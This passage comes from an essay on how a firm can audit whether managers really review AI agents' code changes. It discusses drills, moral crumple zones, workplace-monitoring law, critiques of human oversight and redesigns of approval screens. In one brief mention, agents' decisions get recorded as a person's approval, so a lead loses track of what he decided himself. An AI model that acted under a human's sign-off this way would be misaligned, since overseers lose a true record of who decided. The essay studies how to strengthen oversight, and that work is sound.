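A manager might still study an AI-written justification before approving a rule, in case they are interviewed about it. Comparing the justification with the code is the review the firm wanted, but a manager who only memorizes it knows only the agent's case for the rule. An interviewer can usually tell the difference by asking about the rule's weaknesses, though a well-prepared manager will sometimes get a better grade than they deserve.

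### Blaming the nearest person

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators had shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a filter. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline that mainly blamed human error.

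*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this case to explain how people can be blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish sees the same pattern in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, but it was the safety driver who faced possible criminal charges.

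A drill could easily have this effect, since it starts with the approver and may produce a memorable finding, such as that someone approved 900 lines in 50 seconds. Readers may also tend to blame the person. The blog post *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* describes four experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which 1,801 people judged responsibility for lending decisions. On a 100-point scale, they assigned about 10 points more responsibility to a person who worked with an AI system than to one who worked with another person.

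Elish also gives an example in which the operators escaped most of the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The operators could not have known about the overdoses, because the machine displayed that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate the causes.

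This is another reason to draw cases at random instead of waiting for a loss. The firm can reduce the danger further by having the drill team also interview whoever designed the approval screen and set the workload, and give their decisions as much space in its report as the approver's. The board rarely needs the approver's name. None of this helps if senior managers treat a grade as a verdict on the person, so the firm should decide in advance that one poor grade will not lead to discipline, and treat deliberate falsification separately.

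### Watching the staff

A team that wants better evidence could log approvers' keystrokes or film their screens, but approvers may find this intrusive. In a survey commissioned by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection authority, 70% of people said they would find monitoring at work intrusive, and only 19% said they would feel comfortable taking a new job if they knew the employer would monitor them (ICO, 2023).

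The ICO's guidance, *Employment practices and data protection*, says that employers must monitor workers lawfully and fairly. It warns that excessive monitoring is likely to intrude on workers' private lives. CPO Magazine explains that employers must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to people, whenever monitoring is likely to put workers at high risk. Monitoring keystrokes and collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints, always require one.

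A drill doesn't need such methods, because it can examine one approval using records that the firm already keeps for other purposes. Using those records to assess a person is still monitoring, though, and needs a legal basis. Even a camera that tracked the manager's eyes would show only which lines the manager looked at, not whether they would have refused a worse rule. The firm can learn more, with less intrusion, by asking the manager to write one sentence about what the rule should do.

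### Time taken from better tests

The fraud-rule drill took 24 hours of work. A manager who needs 45 minutes for a proper review could review 32 changes in that time. Thirty-six such drills a year would take as much time as 1,152 reviews.

This objection is right if the firm mainly wants to know whether bad changes get through. Seeded errors measure that more directly, and the firm could add a test that replays past payments and catches a missing phone-number check every time. But drills are better at finding out why bad changes get through. Neither seeded errors nor the replay test would have revealed that the manager thought the engineer had checked the code, while the engineer thought the fraud team had tried the rule.

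It therefore makes sense to run fewer drills and spend the time saved on testing. If the payments firm cut its drills from 36 to 12 a year, it would free 576 hours. It would also know less about the share of empty approvals, because 12 clean drills rule out only rates above about 22%, compared with 8% for 36. A firm that has another way to measure how well its approval step works can probably accept that.

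### A human step that adds nothing

A firm could improve every approval and still gain nothing from having a person approve changes. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot provide this oversight, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe.

As evidence of the first flaw, Green cites research in which people accepted bad advice from algorithms and rejected good advice. Police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised the number of people in detention. Explanations of an algorithm's output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations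 more. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

The second flaw resembles the moral crumple zone. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the system. Drills could add to this false sense of security. Clean drills show only that people thought about the changes, but if a firm announces 29 of them, customers may conclude that its approval step prevents errors.

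The best reply is that the evidence counts against careless oversight more than against oversight itself. Sterz and colleagues describe the research results as mixed. One evaluation that Green himself cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations must design oversight deliberately, appointing and training people for it and giving them enough time and clear responsibilities. They also recommend several layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs while others look for patterns over weeks. Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions about people. Someone approving code has an advantage over a judge because they can run the code and see what it does.

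This reply still rests more on hope than on evidence. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand when oversight works, and Green accepts that how far it can improve is an open empirical question. He would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions, and to keep monitoring both afterwards. He does not want algorithms to run without people.

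Drills can contribute to the monitoring, but they cannot show that the approval step is worthwhile. The payments firm would need to compare results with and without human approval. It could send a random half of its low-risk changes through human approval and the other half through automated checks alone, with a quick way to reverse them, and count the faults from each half that reach customers. If human approval made no difference, the firm should automate those changes openly, however well the managers did in drills.

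### Changes to the approval step

The most useful change to the approval step for making later drills easier is probably to have the approver write a short expectation before seeing the AI's answer. The manager might write, "Should hold about 450 payments a day, and no fewer from new accounts." The system would save this with a timestamp before showing the agent's version. Investigators would then have a record that the manager could not have copied from the agent's summary, although another AI tool might have written it.

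Researchers have tested having people decide before they see the AI's answer, but only as a way to improve decisions. This reduced over-reliance in the experiment that *Cybernetic and Epistemic* describes, but did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds. Neither experiment tested whether a written expectation helps someone establish, weeks later, what the approver thought.

A second change is to add a field for who made the decision, separate from the account that submitted the approval. It could offer choices such as "I examined this change", "I relied on a named colleague" and "An agent decided under a standing policy". The London startup's technical lead could no longer tell which approvals he had decided himself and which he had left to agents, and such a field might have kept a record of this. Filling it in would have to require a login that no agent can use, and people would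 have to be able to choose the third answer without fear of punishment. No one seems to have tested whether people would fill it in honestly.

The firm could also let approvers accept the policy and the code separately. The manager in the fraud drill could then have approved the 50-dollar limit and left the code to somebody else. Salerno and colleagues suggest a similar distinction for permissions, between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also want permission requests to show whether an action can be undone. They based these proposals on their interviews and survey, and did not build or test them.

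There is better evidence on what happens when disagreeing takes more work. According to *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater*, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. When people had to type the correct value as well as flag an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Green notes that some agencies demand a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. These requirements leave a good record of refusals but may also discourage them. It would be fairer to ask for a short reason on a random sample of both approvals and refusals, though this is untested.

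Finally, the firm could ask for approval earlier as well as at the end. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate steps, where they could catch a mistake before the agent built on it. The study suggests that people like earlier approval, but not that it would provide evidence for drills. In the fraud drill, though, the best evidence of the manager's judgement came from the meeting on the payment limit, a day before the agent finished the code. A checkpoint in the approval tool at that stage would give the firm a record of the decision even when nobody takes minutes.
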